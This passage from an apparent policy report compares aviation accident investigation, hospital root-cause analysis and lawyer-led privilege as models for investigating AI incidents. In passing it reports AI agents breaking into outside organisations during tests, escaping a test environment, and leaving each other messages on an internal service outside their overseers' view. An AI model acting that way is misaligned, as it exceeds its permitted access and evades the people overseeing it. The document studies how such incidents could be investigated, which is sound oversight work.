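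Section 1154(b) protects the Board's opinion much more than a witness's confession. If a controller admits a mistake, the admission may appear in a factual report that a plaintiff can use. The section also applies only to civil claims for damages, so it doesn't protect witnesses from being fired or prosecuted. The Air Force's safety boards protect witnesses more, because they keep confidential testimony out of the public report.

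### Cockpit recordings and witness statements

Annex 13 is more protective than American practice in some respects. An older version of its Standard 5.12, which ICAO has since revised, barred investigators from releasing certain records for purposes other than accident investigation: witness statements, medical information, conversations among the people operating the aircraft, and recordings from the cockpit and air traffic control. They could be released for other purposes only if a judicial authority decided that the benefit outweighed the likely harm to this and future investigations.

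ICAO now calls this decision a balancing test. AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) explains that a "competent authority" chosen by each country weighs nine factors for and against disclosure. Cockpit recordings are protected from the moment of the accident, and other records from when investigators take custody of them. Both stay protected after the final report.

Choi and Truxal (2024), in *Accessibility of investigation records from the aircraft accident at Bijlmermeer*, break the test for disclosing records into ten steps. A country might choose a court to decide on records needed for a trial and a government body to handle freedom of information requests. The chosen authority first asks whether someone else holds the original record and whether disclosure would serve the stated purpose. It then weighs the benefits against harm to individuals, companies and future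 investigations, and records its reasons so that later decisions are consistent. In this account, the test does not apply to cockpit recordings and their transcripts, because the authority is not allowed to make them public.

The NTSB publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings, but American law bars it from releasing the audio. A court can admit an unreleased recording only under seal, and a party seeking one must show that it needs the recording for a fair trial. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) traces the ban on releasing audio to a 1988 Delta crash. The crew had been recorded joking about flight attendants' dating habits shortly before take-off, and the tape's release embarrassed the pilots and the airline.

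In 2026 people used AI to get around this protection. The NTSB was investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976, which killed 15 people, and had published spectrograms (images of the frequencies in a sound) of a mysterious noise in the cockpit. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, pointed out that someone could probably turn the images back into audio. John McElhone, a business owner with no background in audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI tools. Others posted their versions online, and the NTSB temporarily took down its dockets for every investigation.

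The investigators had good reason to include the images, which they had made while trying to identify the sound. The images became a privacy breach when it became easy to reconstruct audio from them. An AI developer that publishes redacted transcripts faces a similar risk, because a better model might later infer a customer's name or a missing password from the remaining text. Anyone deciding whether to publish evidence should consider what readers will be able to do with it in a few years.

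Many countries don't follow ICAO's rules closely. SKYbrary reports that an ICAO audit measure of whether countries' laws bar the release of cockpit recordings stood at only 48.91% worldwide in October 2020. Choi and Truxal add that countries often fail to report where their laws depart from the standards. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, evidently sees no conflict between keeping recordings confidential and publishing findings. It opposes any use of onboard recordings outside accident investigations, but it also complains that late, incomplete or unpublished reports deprive the industry of safety lessons.

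### Reporting mistakes before a crash

Accident reports come too late to help the people on board. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

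The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others in aviation can file reports. They give their names on a detachable strip so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes identifying details from the report, and publishes many of the reports in a database.

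People who file safety reports with NASA get limited protection from penalties. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using these reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or criminal offences. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but under its Advisory Circular 00-46 it will not impose a fine or suspension if the reporter filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and the reporter had no FAA violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so the system mainly covers near misses and honest mistakes.

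The best-known evidence that such protection increases reporting comes from Denmark. Danish air traffic controllers saw little reason to report their own errors when doing so could lead to punishment or press coverage. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and generally free of penalties. Air traffic control reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group.

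Confidentiality probably contributed to the sixtyfold increase, but it can't explain all of it, because the same law made it an offence not to report. More reports also don't necessarily mean more safety. Some of the new reports were surely trivial, and even a serious one prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. Before the Washington collision, for example, the FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. The NTSB found that the FAA had not analysed the data well enough or acted on concerns raised by its own local controllers.

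### Weaknesses of the aviation model

The party system lets companies that may have caused a crash help investigate it. Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By* recounts a 2000 warning from RAND, a research organisation, that this conflict of interest could damage, or appear to damage, the integrity of the NTSB's investigations. RAND thought the system worked well enough in most cases but was vulnerable when a company expected to be sued.

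Boeing's record supports the warning. Legal powers are much less useful when investigators don't know that a document exists. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800 in 1996, Boeing didn't give the NTSB a 1980 study of overheating around the fuel tanks of a military version of the same aircraft until 1999. Two months into the Alaska Airlines investigation, Homendy told the Senate that Boeing still hadn't named the 25 members of its door team.

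The Board also relies heavily on the FAA. Featherston and Sterman found that in an average year from 2015 to 2023, NTSB investigators did not travel to the scene of at least 21.8% of fatal crashes. The FAA or others did the on-site work, although the FAA may have contributed to an accident. In the Washington case, at least, the NTSB severely criticised the FAA even though it was a party to the investigation.

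Some investigations are slow and still produce little. Featherston and Sterman describe a 2020 crash near Buffalo that killed a lawyer and his niece. The NTSB investigated for most of two years and concluded that the pilot had lost control "for undetermined reasons". Even a convincing report may change nothing, because the NTSB can only recommend changes. In 1969 it called for collision avoidance systems in all civil aircraft. More than fifty years later, it concluded that a more modern system could have given the crew of flight 5342 its first alert about the helicopter 59 seconds before impact.

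The public record allowed Homendy to list half a century of warnings and name the agency that hadn't acted on them, so none of this shows that publication failed. But that kind of pressure often works slowly, and people can die in the meantime.

### Would the model work for AI?

Aviation investigators start with advantages that an AI investigator may lack.

| | Airliner crash | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
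| How outsiders find out | Usually obvious at once | Perhaps only when the developer searches its logs |
| Who holds the evidence | Airline, manufacturer, air traffic control and others | Often mainly the developer |
| Repeating the event | Simulators and tests on parts | Running the same model again, if investigators can get it |
| Hiding a reporter's identity | Feasible among many thousands of pilots | Difficult among a few large developers |

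The most basic difference from aviation is that AI failures can go unnoticed. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into learned of it only because Anthropic reviewed its records. An investigation board that waited for visible accidents would miss such cases, so either developers would need a legal duty to search for and report them, or the board would need the power to search for them itself.

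Investigators also need evidence that the developer doesn't control. The NTSB could compare what the Washington controller remembered with radio recordings, radar data and the helicopter's own recorder. METR had only the agents' message board to check OpenAI's transcripts against. In an incident with no outside victim, there might be no independent evidence. This makes the duty to preserve records especially important for AI. It would have to cover the exact model version as well as the logs, and investigators would need to be able to run that version, which METR could not do.

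If AI investigators had access to the model, they could replay an incident repeatedly with altered evidence, as Anthropic did. Aviation investigators can't do this with a crew that died in a crash. An outside board with the same access could have tested Anthropic's July explanation without waiting for Anthropic to withdraw it.

The reasons for secrecy also differ. Cockpit audio may contain someone's last words, and sparing the family is a good reason to keep it private. A model's written reasoning raises no comparable concern, though it may contain users' data or details of an attack. Developers may also object on intellectual property grounds, but the NTSB can overrule that kind of objection.

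The party system might transfer less well to AI. When a manufacturer, an airline and a pilots' union all take part, each has a reason to challenge an account that unfairly blames it. An AI developer could easily be the only party with relevant expertise. A board could bring in the affected organisation and the firm that built the test, but a rival developer with the best technical knowledge would also have the most to gain from seeing the evidence. NTSB-style boards, which have been tried for cyberattacks and proposed for AI, would have to solve this problem or employ many more specialists of their own.

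Speed also matters more for AI. Airliners fly for decades, so a report that takes a year can still help most of the fleet, whereas an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. The urgent recommendations of March 2025 are probably a better precedent for AI than the final report of February 2026, because the Board issued them as soon as it understood the danger, before it had determined every cause.

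A confidential system like NASA's could move even faster, and might have helped with the message boards. An OpenAI team first saw agents using one in May. A short, anonymous report then that test agents were leaving each other messages on an internal service would have given other developers something specific to look for. It might not have identified OpenAI, since agents from other companies had done the same. Reports of stranger failures would be harder to keep anonymous, because only one developer might have a model capable of them.

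## Why are hospital root-cause analyses confidential, and do they work?

Hospitals adopted root-cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but not the habit of publishing the results. Anyone can read an NTSB report that finds a controller was overloaded, while a patient may never see an American hospital's analysis finding that a pharmacist misheard their dose. Federal law often stops courts from ordering the hospital to hand it over.

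Supporters of keeping hospital root-cause analyses confidential expect it to make staff more candid, and expect that candour to prevent future mistakes. Confidentiality plausibly does make staff more candid. But researchers have graded thousands of recommendations from these analyses, and their results give much less support to the idea that this candour prevents mistakes.

### A wrong dose of gentamicin

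Staff at a public hospital in Hong Kong gave a patient the wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) uses the case to show how a root-cause analysis can overlook what matters most.

The Hospital Authority, which runs Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes, requires a root-cause analysis of any medication error that could have led to death or permanent harm. The hospital reports the error and nominates a panel. *How to perform a root cause analysis* sets out the usual method, in which the panel reads the documents, interviews the people involved and draws a diagram of how the error came about. The panel then looks for the conditions behind each step, proposes actions to change them, and plans how to measure whether the actions worked.

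In the gentamicin case, the panel listed unclear verbal communication between the nurse, the dispenser and the pharmacist as a root cause, but didn't explain what was unclear. Its remedy was to share the incident at a training forum and in the nurses' meeting. Kwok and colleagues thought the panel should have worked out how and why the communication failed, and then changed that part of the process. The hospital could, for example, have stopped staff from passing on doses by word of mouth.

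Hong Kong's panels leave out the names of patients and staff, and they have eight weeks to send their reports to the Authority's head office. Head office then meets the hospital every six months to check on progress.

If the same error happened in an American hospital, different documents about it would be open to different people. The table applies to a hospital that works with a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses reports from several hospitals.

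| Document | Patient | Court | Regulator | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record, including the dose given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not routinely |
| Incident report required by state law | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Yes | Perhaps as statistics |
| Staff accounts written for the patient safety organisation | Usually not | Only in some criminal cases | Usually not | Mostly as de-identified lessons |
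| Root-cause analysis written for the patient safety organisation | Usually not | Only in some criminal cases | Usually not | Mostly as de-identified lessons |
| De-identified lessons, once released | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some states require hospitals to submit a root-cause analysis after certain serious events. Federal law doesn't protect an analysis that a hospital writes to meet that requirement, so the regulator can read it. The public may still be unable to, because state law in some places, such as Maine, makes these submissions confidential.

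### What federal law protects

Congress created this system by law in 2005. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained why in its guidance on the law, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016). A malpractice suit may compensate one patient, but the threat of lawsuits discourages doctors and hospitals from sharing their mistakes. The Act therefore offers them a safety privilege in return for reporting voluntarily.

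A patient safety organisation must have improving patient safety as its main activity and hold contracts with more than one healthcare provider, and it can't be a health insurer. The hospital sets up a separate internal system for information it intends to send to the organisation. The Act calls this information "patient safety work product", and the definition in the U.S. Code includes root-cause analyses. Protection begins when the hospital documents the information in that system, so staff don't have to rush to send it.

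The privilege is broad. Under the U.S. Code, a patient who sues can't obtain the work product or use it as evidence, and neither can a state disciplinary board. It is also exempt from freedom of information requests. A criminal court can use it, but only after a judge has examined it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each act. American aviation investigations have much less protection, and a bereaved family can use the investigators' factual reports in court.

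Hospitals can also share work product in the ways the Act permits without waiving the privilege. For example, a hospital can send its analysis to a patient safety organisation, which must also keep it confidential. The organisation can pass de-identified material to a national network of databases, and HHS must publish the trends found in that data.

The Act does not protect the original medical record. Doctors and nurses write it to treat the patient, and would have to write it whether or not anyone investigated. Congress wanted hospitals to produce new, franker analysis without patients losing evidence they could already get. If the Act covered medical records, a hospital could keep evidence of a fatal dose out of a lawsuit by sending a copy of the record to a patient safety organisation.

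For many other documents, protection depends on why someone wrote them. A list of the staff on duty is protected if the hospital first compiled it for the patient safety organisation, but not if it did so to prepare for a legal claim. Witnesses such as nurses can still testify about what happened, even if they have written a protected statement.

Some hospitals appear to have abused the distinction. HHS was concerned that they were keeping records required by regulators only in the protected system and then refusing to hand them over. Others seemed to be putting a copy in the protected system, destroying the original, and claiming privilege over the copy. HHS responded that required records are not protected, wherever a hospital keeps them, and that a copy loses its protection if it is the only one left and the hospital is still required to keep the record.

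AI developers would face the same temptation under a similar law. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' transcripts, the security alerts and the messages among on-call staff would correspond to the medical record. A later discussion of why those staff let the test continue would correspond to the protected analysis. A company might prefer to classify the messages as protected analysis too, so legislators would need to list the records that developers can't classify that way.

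The Act also protects employees who report in good faith to a patient safety organisation. A hospital may not dismiss them or deny them promotion for reporting, and they can sue for reinstatement and back pay if it retaliates. A comparable rule for AI evaluators would have provided a clearer test in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, namely whether the researchers had reported in good faith to an approved body.

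State peer-review privilege, which is older than the Act, generally protects the work of committees in which clinicians judge a colleague's care. Its scope varies by state, and the federal Act leaves stronger state protections in place. The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits more than 22,000 healthcare organisations and programmes, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*. It has required root-cause analyses of serious incidents since the 1990s and calls the most serious of these "sentinel events". Hospitals may choose to show the Commission their protected work product, but the Commission can't require them to reveal their communications with a patient safety organisation.

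### Do the analyses lead to safer care?

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviews 302 analyses from one large academic hospital in New York state, covering 2001 to 2008. Teams typically had six to eight members, met once or twice, and interviewed the people involved at those meetings. Their reports went to hospital committees and the state.

Only 106 of the analyses proposed any solution. Training was the most common, at 20%, followed by changes to a process and reminders of existing policy. The paper gives two totals for the number of solutions, 731 in its summary and 499 in its results, so the exact shares are uncertain. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. Staff at the hospital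 kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although a team analysed every case.

Later researchers graded recommendations using criteria from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong actions make the error harder to commit, for example by redesigning a form or equipment to block a dangerous choice. Medium actions, such as checklists, help people but still rely on them to comply. Weak actions, such as training and reminders, rely almost entirely on people behaving differently. Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, applied the criteria in Victoria, Australia, and Kwok and colleagues applied them in Hong Kong. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, applied them to a sample of root-cause analyses and other investigations from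 three Australian states.

| Study | Investigations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227, from 2010 to 2015 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 214, from 2016 to 2018 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300, from 2022 and 2023 | 6% | 51% | 43% |

The results are consistently discouraging. Almost every report in Bowditch and colleagues' sample stated that the investigators had looked at the whole system, yet 47% of the contributing factors concerned the people involved, and 23% of the investigations identified no contributing factors. The average was about three contributing factors per investigation. Bowditch and colleagues contrast this with recent aviation research, in which specialists in human factors (how people interact with equipment and working conditions) found 15 or 16 contributing factors.

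Confidentiality also did not stop investigators from blaming staff. In Hong Kong, 30% of the root causes were that someone had not followed a policy or guideline. Many reports called this a "violation", which implies intent, when the person had just forgotten a check.

But these grades measure the type of action, and an action graded weak can sometimes work. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of 11 studies, cites one in which local managers judged that 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better. The managers were rating changes in their own hospitals, so their ratings aren't very strong evidence either. None of the 11 studies had comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. Bowditch and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence linking hospital investigations to less harm, which is a weaker claim than that investigations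 don't work.

### Is secrecy the problem?

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye during a cataract operation. Two lenses had been in the operating room, and the double check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster about double checks, and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens for another patient.

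The hospital already knew about the first error, so publishing the analysis probably wouldn't have prevented the second. Peerally and colleagues mostly blame how hospitals investigate. The teams are local, often lack expertise, work to tight deadlines, and may stop at a cause that suits everyone. Few hospitals have much incentive to follow up, and estimates of the share of recommended actions they carry out range from 45% to 70%. Peerally and colleagues also warn of a "tombstone effect", in which the report becomes a memorial that lets the hospital claim it has done something.

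Secrecy makes it harder for lessons to spread. Peerally and colleagues found that hospitals tend to write local action plans without sharing them widely, and often fail to tell even their own staff what came of an investigation. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (2025), a review of the English health service, cites a survey of staff who had reported incidents. Only 28% had heard what action followed, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again. The privilege mainly keeps outsiders away, so it can't be blamed for poor communication inside a hospital, though it does make managers cautious.

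Brunton and Lawn (2026), in *Investigating the investigations*, interviewed 15 senior leaders in Australian public healthcare about investigations and the laws that protect them. The leaders thought legal protection helped staff speak openly but limited transparency and the sharing of lessons. The interviews show only what a small group of people who commission investigations believe, but these leaders have no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of laws that protect their own organisations.

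Confidentiality also makes its own effects harder to study. Bowditch and colleagues had to leave out some Queensland reports because the law restricted access to them. None of the grading studies compared protected analyses with unprotected ones, so they can't establish whether secrecy made the recommendations better or worse. However, because state agencies and the Hospital Authority had collected the reports centrally, researchers could grade hundreds of them without publishing any patient's case. Independent researchers could grade AI developers' corrective actions in the same way, which might be a useful compromise between publication and confidentiality.

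Changing the method of investigation may not be enough to change the solutions proposed. England's National Health Service (NHS) has been replacing root-cause analysis with approaches that focus more on the wider system. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (2026) compared 135 solutions from the new kind of investigation in mental healthcare with 57 from the old kind. The new reports mostly met the reform's standards but proposed similar types of solution to the old ones.

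Privilege can encourage people to speak freely in an investigation, but it doesn't make hospitals investigate, and American hospitals often don't. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* reports that the inspector general of HHS (HHS OIG) has found persistently high rates of patient harm over nearly 20 years. HHS OIG estimates that 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, were harmed. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the inspector general had enough information to follow up 48 harmful events that hospitals had detected. The hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11.

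### Telling patients and offering compensation

Some American hospitals have tried communication-and-resolution programmes, in which the hospital tells a harmed patient that something went wrong, investigates, and explains what it found. If the care was at fault, the hospital apologises and offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit.

The University of Michigan's health system ran the best-known early programme for disclosing medical errors, which began in 2001. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared legal claims against the system before and after the programme was fully running.

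| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs at Michigan, adjusted for the number of patient encounters, fell by about 59%. Honesty did not bring the feared surge in expensive claims. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across the state in its later years, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the programme. Michigan also employed its own doctors and insured itself. A hospital that has to negotiate with several outside insurers would find it harder to admit fault and make a quick offer.

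A later Massachusetts study, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia et al., 2018), used a better design. It compared four hospitals, before and after they adopted such a programme, with similar hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, while most other outcomes did not change significantly. Liability trends did not worsen at any of them. An earlier study of the same programme (Mello et al., 2017) found that 91% of the events the programme handled did not qualify for compensation. The median payment for those that did was $75,000, and only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit.

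The Massachusetts results are less dramatic than Michigan's and probably a better guide to what another hospital should expect. But four hospitals is a small sample, and hospitals that volunteer for such a programme may already be better at talking to patients. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* (2024) reviewed five studies of these programmes, three of which found fewer claims, lower costs and faster handling. None of the five measured deaths or injuries. There is reasonable evidence that hospitals can be open with patients without spending more, but not that this openness makes care safer.

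Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* that such programmes improve safety, because investigations run by a hospital's safety leader, without the delays of litigation, are more likely to uncover dangerous systems and disruptive colleagues. The argument makes sense, because a hospital that has promised a patient an explanation has to find one. However, Boothman led Michigan's programme and has a professional stake in its success.

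*Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025) reports that hospitals are still inconsistent in adopting programmes for responding to patient harm, and that clinicians and organisations worry that even measuring these programmes could affect their reputations and legal risk. In *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) give another reason for this reluctance, which is that people who have made a mistake tend to minimise it and hope the problem will go away.

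A hospital may give a patient or family a full explanation without sharing any of it with the public or other hospitals.

### England's "safe space"

England publishes the findings of its national safety investigations and protects the testimony behind them. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) began work in October 2023 with powers under the *Health and Care Act 2022*. It looks for risks that affect patients across the health service. Its reports are not allowed to assess blame or legal liability, and they don't name the people involved.

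Section 122 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* prohibits HSSIB and people connected with it from disclosing protected material, which broadly means the unpublished information they hold for their investigations. People call this protection the "safe space". HSSIB may put protected material in a final report only if it decides that the benefit to patient safety outweighs the possible harm from deterring future witnesses and hindering improvements in care. It can also disclose material to deal with an immediate risk to patients.

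In return, staff have to cooperate. *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, in the journal of the MDU, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, explains that HSSIB can compel healthcare professionals to take part but can't pass on what they submit. The government originally wanted an exemption to let coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, see the protected material. The MDU campaigned against the exemption, and Parliament removed it. Coroners now have to apply to the High Court like anyone else, and HSSIB can argue against disclosure. The court can order it after weighing the interests of justice against the same two harms.

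The final reports also have some protection, because litigants generally can't use them as evidence in legal proceedings, according to MDU Journal's *Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch*. But anyone can read them, which is a large difference from an American patient safety organisation.

An AI investigator with HSSIB's powers could have made OpenAI's staff explain why the test continued after the 27 June alert, and then published the answer without naming them.

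While Parliament was considering the draft law, Action Against Medical Accidents (AvMA), a charity for people harmed by healthcare, warned that a safe space could be used for cover-ups. The worry is reasonable. A bereaved mother may learn from an HSSIB report why hospitals keep missing a certain illness but never find out what the nurse on duty told investigators about her own child. She might also doubt that the report is complete, because she can't see the evidence behind it.

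A father whose three-year-old son, Sam, had died of sepsis replied in HSJ, a trade journal for health managers. He called AvMA's suggestions of a cover-up "cynical and alarmist" and the safe space "essential". His family had been told that Sam was unlucky and that nothing could have saved him, and the health service ombudsman concluded only years later that the death was avoidable. His experience shows that families can be misled without a safe space, though it doesn't prove that one would have brought out the truth sooner.

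The law also leaves families other ways to get answers. AvMA's *Health Services Safety Investigation Body (HSSIB)* points out that HSSIB's investigations don't replace existing ones. A family can still ask for the medical records, complain, attend an inquest or sue, and healthcare providers have a separate legal duty to tell patients about serious incidents. The safe space would be much harder to defend if HSSIB's investigation were the only one.

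Staff also have to believe that the protection will hold. A proposal to move HSSIB's functions into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can take action against them, has raised doubts about whether they would. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, argues that HSSIB's independent role is important and should be kept, and notes that nearly two-fifths of NHS staff don't feel safe to speak up. Even if the law still prohibited disclosure, a nurse might hesitate to confide in an investigator who worked for the same organisation as the inspectors, much as American pilots once hesitated to report to the FAA.

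## What does an investigation led by lawyers keep secret?

Hospitals and aviation boards get their confidentiality from laws written for safety investigations. AI developers have no such law, so a developer that wants to keep its findings private usually relies on the ordinary rules that protect a client's dealings with its lawyers. Courts developed those rules to help people get legal advice and prepare for lawsuits. The rules affect both what investigators write down and who may read it.

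### What the protection covers

The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid government officials to win business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad and then, with help from outside lawyers, interviewed them and other employees. The company voluntarily reported some of the payments to the U.S. government. The tax authority then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

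Upjohn relied on attorney-client privilege, which lets a client refuse to disclose confential communications made to obtain legal advice. A lower court had limited the privilege to the senior managers who would act on the advice, because it feared that a broader privilege would create a "zone of silence" around companies. The Supreme Court rejected that limit and protected junior employees' answers too, because these employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and often know what its lawyers need to find out.

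Work-product protection covers material prepared because litigation is expected. Under Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an opponent can get such a document by showing that they have a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. A lawyer's own opinions and mental impressions have stronger protection. The Supreme Court extended this stronger protection to notes of witness interviews because they show what the lawyer thought important.

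Neither rule makes a fact secret. Upjohn gave the tax authority a list of the employees its lawyers had interviewed, and officials questioned about 25 of them. An employee could refuse to reveal what they had told the lawyer, but not what they knew about the payments. People still confuse the two. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who relied on this distinction to demand the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. The distinction would help her question witnesses about the events, but it doesn't entitle her to the lawyer's notes.

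Suppose lawyers interviewed the OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June that the cyber test could go on. The lawyers' notes would probably be protected, but the alert, the staff's messages that day and the agents' transcripts probably wouldn't be, just as a hospital's medical records aren't. A plaintiff could demand those records and question the staff under oath. Members of the public can't do either, so they may never learn some facts even though no rule makes them secret.

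European rules can protect less than American ones. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice refused to protect a company's messages with its in-house lawyer in a competition investigation by the European Commission. English courts generally treat only employees authorised to seek legal advice as the lawyer's client, a limit similar to the one the US Supreme Court rejected in *Upjohn*. A separate protection can apply once a lawsuit is in prospect. In 2018 Germany's constitutional court let prosecutors use files seized from the Munich office of Jones Day, the American law firm Volkswagen had hired to investigate its emissions cheating. A developer that operates in both the United States and Europe therefore can't assume that an interview note will stay confidential in both.

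### How lawyers run a technical investigation

Lawyers rarely know how to investigate a computer intrusion, so they hire people who do. American courts extend attorney-client privilege to consultants who help a lawyer give legal advice, and companies have built a routine around this rule. The best account of it comes from Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. A typical investigation goes like this:

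1. The company calls a law firm. Some insurers' emergency numbers connect directly to one.
2. The law firm, the company and a forensic firm sign an agreement that puts the investigators under the lawyers' direction. Many lawyers prefer a forensic firm that has never worked for the company, and some have the company pay from its legal budget.
3. The lawyers set rules for communication. Investigators can usually ask engineers for logs directly, but a lawyer joins any conversation about weaknesses or mistakes.
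4. A small group of decision-makers hears the overall findings. Engineers who know the systems best may have to leave a call once they have answered their questions.
5. The lawyers decide whether the investigators will write a report. If so, the lawyers usually receive it first and ask for changes. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs".

An AI developer could follow the same steps after a model escapes a test environment. Its lawyers would hire specialists in model behaviour and network security, and the people who trained the model might hear only some of the specialists' conclusions.

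### When courts reject the protection

Capital One, an American bank, followed most of this routine after a hacker stole the data of 100 million customers in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to breaches. On 20 July it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later all three signed an agreement for Mandiant to provide the same services under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant finished its report on 4 September. The report went to Debevoise and then to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

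Capital One's customers sued over the data breach and asked for Mandiant's report. In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia considered the request in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. The judge asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and whether Mandiant would have written much the same report without that prospect. Litigation was clearly likely, but Capital One couldn't show that the lawyers' involvement had made a difference to the report, so it had to hand it over. The bank had initially paid for the work from a fund for "business critical" expenses, and later relabelled some payments as legal costs.

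The judge also treated the report's wide circulation as evidence that the bank needed it for business reasons. This discourages companies from letting people learn from a report, because the more widely they share it, the harder it may be to protect from disclosure. Capital One warned that the ruling would push companies to hire unfamiliar investigators. The judge replied that companies could use different firms, teams or instructions for legal work. Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues lend some support to the bank's warning. Many lawyers now prefer to hire a new forensic firm, and investigators complained that a new firm has to learn the company's systems in the middle of an emergency.

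In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the law firm Clark Hill to disclose a report by the consultancy Duff & Phelps on a hack, after which its client Guo Wengui had sued the firm. According to NYU's *Court Chips Away at Privilege Protections for Cyber Forensic Reports*, Clark Hill claimed that its existing security vendor, eSentire, had run an ordinary investigation while Duff & Phelps ran a separate, protected one under outside lawyers. But eSentire had produced no comparable report, and Clark Hill offered no sworn statement that a separate business investigation had taken place, as the law firm WSGR points out. Duff & Phelps had also recommended security fixes, and its report had gone to Clark Hill's managers, its IT staff and the FBI.

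Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, lost a similar argument in Pennsylvania that July. Its contract with the forensic firm stated that the investigation's purpose was to find out whether a breach had happened. The court reasoned that if Rutter's didn't yet know whether there had been a breach, it could hardly have been preparing for a lawsuit over one. The investigators had also worked alongside the company's IT staff and given their report directly to the company.

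### When courts uphold it

FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, hired two law firms in 2020 to investigate a bribery scandal (KJK, *FirstEnergy and the Future of Privilege*, 2025). Shareholders sued and asked for the investigation files. The trial court ordered FirstEnergy to disclose them because it thought the company had wanted business advice and had later used the results for business decisions (Wachtell Lipton, 2025). In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order.

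McGuireWoods' *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work Product Principles for High-Stakes Internal Investigations* (2025) explains that a company can use legal advice to make business decisions without losing the privilege. The appeals court also considered fact-finding part of the lawyers' job. Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* quotes the line "There is no such thing as legal advice without facts."

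| Case | Arrangement | Was the material protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | One inquiry for the payment-card companies and another for lawyers | Yes, for the lawyers' inquiry |
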